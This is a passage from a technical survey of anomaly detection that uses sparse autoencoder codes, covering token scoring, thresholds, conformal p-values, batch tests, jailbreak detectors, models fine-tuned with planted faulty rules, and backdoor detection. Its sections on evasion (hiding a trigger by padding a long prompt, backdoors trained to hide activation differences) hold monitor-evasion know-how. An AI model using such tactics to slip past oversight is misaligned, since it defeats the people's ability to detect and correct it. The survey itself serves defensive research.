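The methods that use class labels all beat the one that doesn't, whether or not they use an SAE. Among those that use one layer, the class activation profiles score within the range of the dense methods. MDS++ did better in Oh and colleagues' own implementation, though Shin and Kim measured a slightly lower AUROC for it (0.879, with an FPR95 of 41.2%). SAID, which uses extra layers, is barely ahead of MDS++ on these five sets.

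These results give little reason to think that the sparse basis itself improves detection. To test this, SAID's score would have to be applied to the raw activations of the same layers, with the same class averages, and no one has done so. For now, the best argument for the sparse codes is that they can help explain an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model label SAID's latents, and the labels of the most active latents fit the image more often for normal images than for unfamiliar ones.

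The detector also relies on the classifier to predict the right class. ViT-B/16 misclassifies about 19% of normal images, so the detector compares them with the wrong class. This does little harm if the classifier confuses two kinds of dog with similar profiles, but predicting an unrelated class can cause a false alarm. Anomalies that resemble a class are also difficult to detect because, according to Shin and Kim, they activate the class's characteristic directions much as normal images do, while more distant anomalies mostly don't.

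### A test without class labels

Benson and colleagues (November 2026) used nearest-neighbour distance in SAE codes without classes. Each vector in their data summarises a year of satellite images for one 10-metre pixel of land. Two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, produce these vectors, and the SAEs turn each one into a code with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active.

Benson and colleagues tried to predict where a regression model would fail. They trained the model on pixels from some places to estimate canopy height or elevation, then applied it to places farther away or with a different climate. They scored each new pixel by its mean distance to the five nearest training pixels, giving more weight to the latents that mattered most for predicting the target. They then used rank correlation to measure how well these distances ranked the pixels by the size of the model's errors, and repeated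 the test for 88 choices of held-out pixels per target.

| Target and data | Cases where SAE codes ranked errors better than raw vectors | Median gain in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy height, AlphaEarth | 77 of 88 | +0.17 |
| Canopy height, Tessera | 75 of 88 | +0.21 |
| Elevation, AlphaEarth | 41 of 88 | 0.00 |
| Elevation, Tessera | 49 of 88 | +0.02 |

Benson and colleagues suggest that canopy height depends on vegetation type, which a few latents can mark as present or absent. Elevation varies within every landscape type, so no small group of latents can identify pixels with unusual elevations.

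Even the gain for canopy height may not have come from what the SAE learned. They repeated the test with random directions, keeping only the 16 largest positive values for each pixel. This untrained code gained as much as the SAE on AlphaEarth (+0.19) and about a third as much on Tessera (+0.07). Sparsity and the weights together seem to be enough on AlphaEarth, unlike in the similarity searches described earlier, where a random dictionary did worse than raw activations.

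An unweighted distance gained less in a related set of tests, so the weights matter. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation reduced the unweighted gain from +0.05 to +0.02. The same step lets rare latents dominate diagonal Mahalanobis distance. An anomaly detector usually has no target to predict and therefore has no such weights.

A long distance also doesn't mean that a model is making mistakes. Rainey and colleagues trained image classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then applied a nearest-neighbour distance detector to four of them. The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the noise-free simulated images, but the classifiers recognised these images well. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, on which the classifiers were less accurate.

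### Language models without classes

A language model has no fixed set of image classes, so a class-profile method needs a substitute for the class average. The simplest choice is one average over all clean codes, but for a TopK SAE with on/off codes, cosine similarity to this average is proportional to the sum of the active latents' firing rates. It is therefore another single-latent score. It is a poor one because a dense latent with a rate of 0.5 counts as much as 25 latents with a rate of 0.02, while a never-seen latent counts almost the same as one with a rate of 0.0001. Token A scores 2% lower than the ordinary token, D scores 10% lower, and B scores the same.

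Another option is to use the token itself as the class and average the codes of all its clean occurrences. This might suit common tokens, but most are too rare to average reliably. If a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens follows Zipf's law, only about 250 would occur at least 300 times in a million clean tokens, though these would make up nearly half of the text. The class could also be the input's task, prompt template or tool, if the monitor has that information.

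Without labels, the detector can cluster the clean codes and compare each input with its nearest cluster. The test of safe and harmful responses described under Gaussian distance did this with 50 or 100 clusters. Clusters can also reveal an unusual pair of common latents. Suppose one of token B's two latents responds to court judgments, the other to recipes, and one cluster contains exactly the 20,000 clean tokens on which the court latent fired. The recipe latent is common overall but never fired in this cluster, so its surprisal, with the usual smoothing, rises from 3.9 to 10.6 nats when the detector uses the cluster's firing rates instead of the overall rates. The difference of 6.7 nats is the size of the pair's smoothed PMI.

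Cosine similarity to the cluster's average would mostly miss this, because only one of B's 50 latents doesn't belong. Real clusters are also less tidy. If there are too few clusters, each average mixes several subjects, so the recipe latent may no longer be rare in B's cluster. If there are too many, each contains too few clean tokens to estimate the latents' firing rates, and ordinary text that falls between two clusters looks anomalous.

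## From token scores to a decision about an input

Most of the scores so far apply to one token, but a monitor usually has to classify a whole prompt, which may have a dozen tokens or many thousands. How it combines the token scores affects which anomalies it can detect and how many false alarms it raises on long prompts.

### Ways to combine tokens

Scoring only the last token takes the least compute. In most language models, each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can summarize the prompt. But that summary may leave out an anomaly that occurred earlier.

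The mean over tokens suits an anomaly that affects the whole prompt, such as an unfamiliar language, but one odd token in 500 barely changes the mean. The maximum detects the odd token but doesn't reflect the scores of the other tokens. The sum is the mean times the number of tokens, so without a correction it mostly measures length.

A monitor can also pool the codes before scoring them, by combining all the prompt's tokens into a single code in which a latent is active if it fired on any token. If five tokens each activate a different never-seen latent, the highest novelty count of any token is 1, but the count for this union is 5. If one never-seen latent fires on 30 tokens, it adds 30 to the sum of the token counts but only 1 to the union's count. Firing rates for the union have to be measured on whole clean prompts, like the document counts described earlier.

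Results from related tasks don't favour one method. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for recognising environmental topics in text, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. When Clavié and colleagues pooled SAE codes for text search, the sum did slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because repeated weak activations are also evidence.

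*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows that taking the maximum score over tokens can fail to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. It used probes, small classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests from the last token's activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 72.2% of jailbreak prompts and 23.0% of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects. When its highest output over all tokens was used instead, it flagged 100% of both. The harmless prompts had an average maximum of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising the threshold would have left little room to separate them from jailbreaks.

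Doda did better with a model of how the activations change from token to token, dividing its score by the number of tokens. It flagged 98.1% of jailbreaks and 9.5% of the harmless prompts. However, it has to be trained on harmful examples, unlike a detector fitted only on clean data.

### How scores grow with length

Even on clean text, a longer prompt has more chances to contain an unusual token. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that summed surprisal on clean tokens averages 196 nats with a standard deviation of 14, and that a new latent appears once in 2,500 tokens. If the sums are roughly Gaussian and tokens are independent, clean prompts look like this:

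| Tokens in the prompt | Typical highest summed surprisal | Average novelty count of the union | Prompts with at least one new latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 227 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 500 | 238 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 247 | 2 | 86% |

Token D, with its five rare latents, scores 222, which is below the typical maximum token score in a clean prompt of only 50 tokens. A fixed threshold of 240 would flag about 4% of clean prompts with 50 tokens, 34% of those with 500 and 98% of those with 5,000.

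Real tokens are not independent, so measuring this growth is safer than calculating it. The simplest correction is to sort clean prompts into bands by length and compare each new prompt only with those in its own band. In the example, keeping false alarms below 1% would mean flagging a 50-token prompt only if it had at least two new latents, a 500-token prompt only if it had at least three, and a 5,000-token prompt only if it had at least seven.

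This controls false alarms but doesn't make anomalies in long prompts easier to detect. A trigger that activates three never-seen latents would raise an alarm in a short prompt but usually not in a very long one, so an attacker could hide it by adding ordinary text. Splitting long prompts into windows of 500 tokens helps. Ten windows give ten chances of a false alarm, so each window needs a stricter threshold. Even so, four never-seen latents in one window would be enough to raise an alarm.

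When all inputs are about the same length, one threshold is enough. *TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, monitors up to 32 tokens of each response. It records the highest value of the monitoring signal in each harmless response and sets the threshold from these maxima. Its target false-alarm rate of 5% therefore applies to whole responses, not single tokens.

### Special tokens

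The marker at the start of a prompt can dominate these scores. Language models often produce extremely large activations at a few positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, but only 3% once they excluded the first position. Their Llama SAEs used 62 latents for this direction. These latents fired almost exclusively at the first position, and only 3% of them reappeared with another random seed.

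Suppose the start marker in the invented example activates 50 latents that fire nowhere else. If clean documents have 500 tokens, each of these latents has a firing rate of 0.002, and the marker's summed surprisal is 311 nats. Every prompt would have a maximum token score of about 311 nats, whether or not it contained token D. If someone collected the clean codes without the marker but left it in when running the detector, every prompt would appear to contain 50 never-seen latents.

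Leaving out such markers, as Clarke and colleagues did when they counted pairs, may not fix the problem in every model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one direction still held 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, so other positions presumably have the same problem. Listing the highest-scoring tokens in clean prompts helps show whether the same marker or position keeps appearing.

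### Thresholds and conformal p-values

Once each prompt has a single score, one can set the threshold using clean prompts that were not used to fit the model. To flag about 1% of clean prompts, one could score 10,000 of these held-out prompts and use the 100th highest score as the threshold.

A conformal p-value makes the same comparison for each new prompt. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat low scores as anomalous. With high scores as anomalous, their formula becomes:

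p = (1 + number of clean prompts that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out clean prompts. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as these, the chance that p is at or below 0.01 is at most 1%. This limit on false alarms holds for any score, even one from a model that describes SAE codes badly, though such a model will miss anomalies.

The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 clean prompts. With exactly 999, the detector raises an alarm only if a new prompt scores higher than all of them. The guarantee is also only an average over the clean sets one might have collected, and a particular set can be unlucky:

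| Held-out clean prompts | Clean prompts that may score at least as high | 95% range for the actual false alarms per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 9,999 | Up to 9 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| 99,999 | Up to 99 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of clean sets, such as 95%, instead of only on average across them. By the rule of three, a detector that flags only prompts scoring above every clean one needs about 3,000 clean prompts in each length band for 95% confidence that its false-positive rate there is at most 1 in 1,000.

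### When normal traffic differs from the clean data

None of these guarantees holds if real traffic differs from the clean prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activations or gradients, though not SAE codes. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated prompts, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real traffic gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample size wasn't the main cause.

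Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one kind of attack but caught only 0.2% of those prompts when the threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Nearly all of them scored higher than most normal prompts but lower than the top 5% of normal prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. An SAE score with a high AUROC could have the same weakness.

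### How many alerts are real

Anomalies are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of anomalies. The table shows what share of its alerts are real:

| Anomalies in the traffic | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
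| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

In the bottom right cell, a million prompts contain 100 anomalies. The detector catches 80 of them and also flags about 1,000 normal prompts. The table overstates how well strict thresholds perform, because a real detector catches fewer anomalies as its false-alarm rate falls.

If prompts can wait for review, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can directly limit the share of alerts that are false. It ranks the p-values of m prompts from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the target limit, and flags the first k prompts. Bates and colleagues prove that the share of false alerts is at most q on average when the p-values are conformal.

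The procedure needs a lot of clean data to find rare anomalies. With q = 10% and 10,000 prompts to review, it can flag a single prompt only if that prompt's p-value is at most 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 clean prompts. With 9,999 clean prompts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, so the procedure flags either no prompts or at least ten.

### Testing a batch instead of a prompt

Some anomalies are too weak to detect in one prompt but show up in a large batch. Suppose an attacker's prompts score one standard deviation higher than normal prompts on average. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector catches fewer than 2% of them. If the attacker's prompts make up 5% of a batch of 10,000, the detector flags about nine of them along with about ten normal prompts. But the batch's average score is 0.05 standard deviations above normal, which is clearly unusual because the averages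 of normal batches this large typically vary by only 0.01.

This requires a precise estimate of the normal average, so the clean set should be much larger than the batch. Bates and colleagues show how a small clean set affects Fisher's test, which combines the p-values in a batch by adding their logarithms. If the clean scores happen to be a little low, every p-value in the batch is a little too low, and these errors add up. When the batch is three times as large as the clean set, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. By their formula, the rate falls to 5.8% when the clean set is ten times as large as the batch.

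A batch test is also more sensitive to harmless changes. A new group of customers or a public holiday could shift the average by 0.05 standard deviations just as easily as an attack could.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained versions of Mistral 7B to answer by a faulty rule when certain names appeared in the prompt, then compared methods that evaluate whole batches of inputs with methods that score each input separately. It concluded that detection works better with batches, since the best batch method had an average AUROC of 0.94 and the best per-input method had 0.87. Johnston and colleagues later found a smaller gap on Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.791 for the batch method and 0.762 for the best per-input method.

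The batch method, called quantum entropy, still gives each input its own score. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted data varies equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test batch varies more. Inputs that lie far out along the strongest of these directions score highest. The anomalies here shared one cause, and EleutherAI points out that batch methods may not help if each anomaly is of a new kind. All these batch results come from raw activations, since Johnston and colleagues used SAE codes only to score inputs one at a time.

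Two other methods test the batch as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tries to detect attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries, each of which may look ordinary. It turns the queries into vectors and measures how far the batch's distribution is from that of harmless batches. It flags the whole batch without identifying which queries are suspicious.

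*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from 2026, applies a similar idea to a language model's hidden states. Its reference data contains only attack-free prompts, and the test checks whether incoming prompts follow the same distribution, even when attacks are heavily diluted by normal traffic. It also returns the directions in activation space along which the two sets of prompts differ. On the llama3-jailbreaks data set, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also found that jailbreaks form two groups with nearly perpendicular directions, one for direct requests and one for requests wrapped in elaborate instructions.

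This test didn't use SAE codes either, though they seem well suited to batch testing because a latent's firings can be summed across prompts. In a batch of a million tokens, a latent with a firing rate of 0.0001 should fire about 100 times. If it fires 300 times, spread over many prompts, something has probably changed, even if no single prompt looks unusual.

### Ranking latents by how much they shift

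Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use SAE codes in roughly this way. They compare a small clean set with a set of inputs that may contain a backdoor trigger, and give each latent i a score:

s_i = |suspect mean_i − clean mean_i| / (clean standard deviation_i + ε)

The means are the latent's average activations on the two sets, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method picks the k latents with the highest scores and resets their activations to the values they have in a reference model without the backdoor.

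With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 61–100% to at most 15.4% in every setting, across three language models and three data sets. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. These figures are best-case because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest success rate they reached without much loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure that rate. Still, the results suggest that a latent's shift from clean data can help locate a backdoor.

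The formula favours rare latents for the same reason diagonal Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose a latent never fires on the clean set but fires once, with an activation of 1, in 1,000 suspect inputs. With ε = 0.0001, it scores 10. A latent that fires with the same strength on 20% of clean inputs and 80% of suspect ones scores only 1.5, although its change is far better evidence of a difference between the sets. The shift also depends on the fraction of suspect inputs that contain the trigger. If a latent responds only to the trigger, its shift is 100 times smaller when one in 100 suspect inputs contains the trigger than when all of them do.

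This method scores each latent across many inputs, but an anomaly detector needs a score for each input. It could compute one by summing the input's activations on the highest-ranked latents, but it would first need a batch with enough anomalies to identify those latents.

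## Rarity and Gaussian scores tested on language models with planted behaviour

Most of the experiments on SAE codes so far used images, typos or harmful text. In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues tested two SAE scores on a problem closer to the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. Their language models had learned to answer the same questions by two rules, and the task was to detect when a model switched to the faulty rule. A research update from EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose worked, gives further details.

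### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. Bob's rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so the model should judge 31 + 46 = 87 to be false for Alice and true for Bob. In the language inference task, the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob's rule depends only on whether the second contains words such as "not" or "never".

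Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Alice's answers from each layer, then applied Mahalanobis distance to the probes' outputs. This distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the same name, so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts that lacked "Alice".

Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each task, then split the prompts as follows:

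| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names |
| Questions | Easiest 25% | Hardest 25% |
| Use | Fitting the detector | Measuring how well it separates the two groups |

The two sets share no questions. On Mistral, using more names made detection harder, or no easier, on every task except modular addition.

The split imitates a situation where people can check only a model's easy answers. It also makes Alice's test prompts differ from the trusted set in name and difficulty. A good detector has to ignore these differences and still flag Bob's prompts.

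Johnston and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on layers 23 and 29 of base Llama's 32 layers, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. The SAEs were probably EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, a public set that covers only these two layers. EleutherAI trained that set on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text, and Neuronpedia lists about 262,000 latents for layer 29 (*29-ELEUTHER_GP-RES-262K*). If these were the SAEs used, a very broad dictionary was applied to very narrow clean data, so most latents would never have fired on the trusted set.

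### Near-perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

The table gives AUROCs on Llama after combining each detector's scores across layers. The novelty count and diagonal Mahalanobis distance use SAE codes, and the other two use raw activations.

| Task | Novelty count | Diagonal Mahalanobis | Raw Mahalanobis | Raw local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
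| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Modular addition | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Language inference | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Population of a city | 0.481 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
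| Science questions | 0.455 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.572 |
| Mean | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

None of the scores performs close to its mediocre mean on any task. The novelty count, for example, averages 0.997 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.477 on the other five.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model never properly learned the planted behaviour. EleutherAI checked this by measuring how much better the model predicted each persona's own answers than the other persona's, and taking the smaller of the two differences. For Llama, the smaller difference was below zero on science questions, language inference and hemispheres, so at least one persona didn't behave as intended. Johnston and colleagues also list science questions and hemispheres as failures, but not language inference. Mistral failed on modular addition, and both models failed on a task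 about authors, which is not in the table.

The means include the three tasks that Llama failed to learn. Excluding those tasks raises the means to 0.846 for the novelty count, 0.843 for diagonal Mahalanobis, 0.857 for raw Mahalanobis and 0.843 for the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor's lead therefore comes entirely from tasks with little or no planted behaviour to detect.

Llama learned the planted behaviour for population and sentiment, so the scores missed behaviour that was present. On sentiment, the batch method that also uses unlabelled test prompts had an AUROC of 0.789, so the raw activations contained a usable difference between the two personas. The scores fitted only on trusted data didn't detect it. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority.

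### What the correlation of 0.99 means

Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the novelty count on SAE codes and Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. They suggest that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions.

However, the correlation compares AUROCs, with one point for each task and layer. Two layers and ten tasks give at most 20 points, clustered near 1 and 0.5. Any two scores that succeed on arithmetic and fail elsewhere would have highly correlated AUROCs. In the table above, the two columns have a correlation of 0.99 across all ten tasks but only 0.47 across the five non-arithmetic ones. A variable that is 1 for arithmetic tasks and 0 for the others has a correlation of 0.998 with the novelty count's AUROCs.

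The figure also does not show that the two scores flag the same prompts. In the typo experiment by Suresh and colleagues, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance had fairly similar AUROCs when 20% of words had typos, but their scores on individual stories had a correlation of −0.07. The correlation rose to 0.66 when 80% of words had typos. The novelty count and raw Mahalanobis distance might also make different mistakes on the quirky models, in which case combining them could help. Johnston and colleagues tried combining activation scores with scores based on the estimated effects of changing activations. The AUROCs of the two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.60, but a simple combination brought no improvement.

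### How far apart the two groups lie

One explanation for the similar results is that both scores depend on how much the model's activations differ between Alice's and Bob's prompts. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues measured this as:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations of the two groups. The denominator is the total variance of all the test activations, summed over every direction. If the groups are equally large, the difference between their averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance.

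Raw Mahalanobis distance never had a high AUROC when S was below 0.01, and rarely had a low one when S was above 0.1. For equal groups, these values correspond to 0.25% and 2.5% of the variance, so a small difference between the groups can be enough for a high AUROC. EleutherAI describes the relationship as S-shaped, with three exceptions, all individual layers of Mistral that did well despite low separation. Llama's groups were closer together than Mistral's, which fits Llama's worse results on non-arithmetic tasks.

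A model can also give clearly different answers while its internal states remain close together. Separation in the models' outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation of their internal states.

The measure needs labelled examples of Bob's prompts, so it can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one from clean data alone. It also doesn't account for how far both groups are from the trusted set. Suppose harder questions and new names activate an average of 20 never-seen latents on Alice's test prompts, with a standard deviation of 5. If Bob's rule adds one more, the novelty count has an AUROC of only about 0.56. The rule would have to add ten for the AUROC to reach 0.92.

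Results from a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps activations to a simple distribution, also suggest that the choice of features wasn't the main obstacle. The flow was trained on the base model. Mahalanobis distance on its outputs had a mean AUROC of 0.737, about the same as on raw activations. Scoring the outputs under the simple distribution itself, without refitting anything to the trusted prompts, gave only 0.581. EleutherAI attributes this lower score to a shift caused by either the fine-tuning or the prompts. Firing rates published for a base model would probably be unreliable for the same reason.

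### Detecting the rule or detecting the name

The scores may instead just detect Bob-like names, whichever rule the model uses. Fine-tuning teaches the model to sort names into two groups, and a detector could pick up on that sorting alone. Mistral failed to learn the planted behaviour on modular addition, yet the local outlier factor on its activations had an AUROC of 0.999, which supports this explanation.

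The position of the name may matter too. In Mallen and colleagues' addition prompts, the name comes right before the answer, while in their language inference prompts it comes at the start. If Johnston and colleagues kept this order and took activations near the end of the prompt, the name would be easier to detect in the addition prompts. Position can't be the whole explanation, because detection also worked on some of Mistral's non-arithmetic tasks.

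On Llama, the novelty count had an AUROC of 0.747 on questions where the two rules give the same answer and 0.715 where they differ, so the scores don't depend on the answer being wrong. This is desirable in a detector of mechanisms, but a detector of names would behave the same way.

A control model could help separate the two explanations. It would use the correct rule for every name but learn some harmless difference between the groups, such as ending Bob's answers with a different punctuation mark. If the scores still flagged Bob's prompts, they would be detecting the group of names rather than the faulty rule. Scoring Alice's prompts with old and new names, and with easy and hard questions, would also help show how much each change raises the scores on its own.

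Label shift also complicates the science and population tasks. More than 99% of correct answers were "true" for the easy science questions and "false" for the hard ones, and the population task had a similar shift. An unfamiliar answer could therefore make Alice's test prompts look anomalous. This may be why raw Mahalanobis distance scored 0.365 on science questions, well below chance. Detection can still work despite the shift, since the local outlier factor scored 0.987 on the population task with Mistral.

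### What the comparison left out

The SAE scores used two late layers, while the raw scores used many more. At layer 10, which had no SAE, raw Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.616 on hemispheres and 0.621 on population, compared with 0.517 and 0.491 across layers. An SAE at an earlier layer might have done slightly better on these tasks.

Johnston and colleagues also didn't retrain the SAEs after fine-tuning, so any new direction that a faulty rule depends on may have no latent. They ran no SAE scores on Mistral, where raw activations revealed more of the planted behaviour. They applied the local outlier factor only to dense features and didn't test pairs of latents, so neither SAE score would have detected a faulty rule that combines familiar latents in a new way, like token B in the invented example.

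### Later tests on unfamiliar topics and styles

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, provide a second test of the novelty count, on unfamiliar topics rather than planted behaviour. They want to stop a specialised assistant from answering requests outside its subject. They average the codes of a prompt's tokens at each layer of Gemma 2, drop latents that are common on broad text, and keep the ten strongest of the rest.

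Their simplest score counts how many of these latents also appeared in the normal text. Since there are always ten per layer, this ranks prompts in exactly the reverse order of the novelty count. It had an average AUROC of 0.845 over 12 pairings of normal and unfamiliar text. Counting pairs that join a latent in one layer to a latent in the next raised the AUROC to 0.916, and extending the pairs to a third layer gave 0.913.

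This is encouraging for pair scores, although the pairs join codes from two layers rather than latents within one code. Part of the gain may come from the rarity of individual latents, since rare latents form many unseen pairs.

Their main method replaces the count with −ln P(j | i), the surprisal of latent j given latent i in the previous layer, averaged over all pairs. Apart from a constant, this equals the surprisal of j minus the pair's PMI, so it combines single-latent and pair rarity. The table compares its AUROCs with those of a likelihood ratio, the ratio between the probabilities that the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the normal text assign to a prompt.

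| Normal and unfamiliar text | SAE score, Gemma 2 2B | SAE score, Gemma 2 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news topic against three others (four splits) | 0.88–0.98 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| 150 kinds of request against others (CLINC150) | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |
| Newsgroup posts against four other data sets | 0.917–0.985 | 0.954–0.988 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.995–0.999 |

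The SAE score clearly wins on news topics but loses elsewhere. It does worst when the normal data covers 150 kinds of request, and Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the latents are too coarse to tell such narrow categories apart. Some of the mistakes on news are understandable, since when the normal topic was business, the technology articles that looked most normal were mainly about earnings and markets.

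They also tested a related sequence model on raw activations. Its mean AUROC on the news splits was 0.753, compared with 0.912 on SAE codes. This isn't a strong baseline, because it kept only the 32 strongest entries of each raw vector. They did not test Mahalanobis distance on the full vectors, although it did about as well as SAE scores on the quirky models.

Suresh and colleagues likewise found that their energy score responds to harmless changes in style. On the small model trained on simple stories, the average score was 527.9 for normal stories and 568.7 for stories with typos in half their words. More modern poetry averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so a threshold low enough to catch the typos would also flag much of Shakespeare.

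### Backdoors

Backdoors would be a cleaner test, but most work that uses SAEs against them starts from examples of the attack. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for example, runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, then picks the latents whose activations differ most. This requires a trigger and a clean copy of the model. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an AUROC for detecting a standard language-model backdoor with a score fitted only on clean SAE codes.

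Results for raw activations give some idea of what to expect. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply under certain conditions and fitted detectors only on trusted prompts. Their own method makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs.

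| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | Weight-change method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger phrase, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Training also hides the difference in activations | 0.660 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance worked better as the model learned the trigger phrase more thoroughly, but it was close to chance when the trigger was an ordinary fact about the user. A software engineer's biography contains nothing unusual in itself, so single-latent rarity would probably do poorly too. A pair or whole-set score might do better if the hostile reply makes familiar latents activate in new combinations.

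The last row is a harder problem for any SAE score. An SAE computes its code from the activation alone, so if training made the activations of triggered and normal prompts follow the same distribution, their codes would also follow the same distribution. The weight-change method avoids this limit, but it needs gradient computations and many passes through the model, whereas most activation scores need only one pass per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation score to select suspicious inputs for the slower method to check. With an obfuscated backdoor, the fast score would need a low threshold, since any triggered prompt it failed to flag would never reach the second check.
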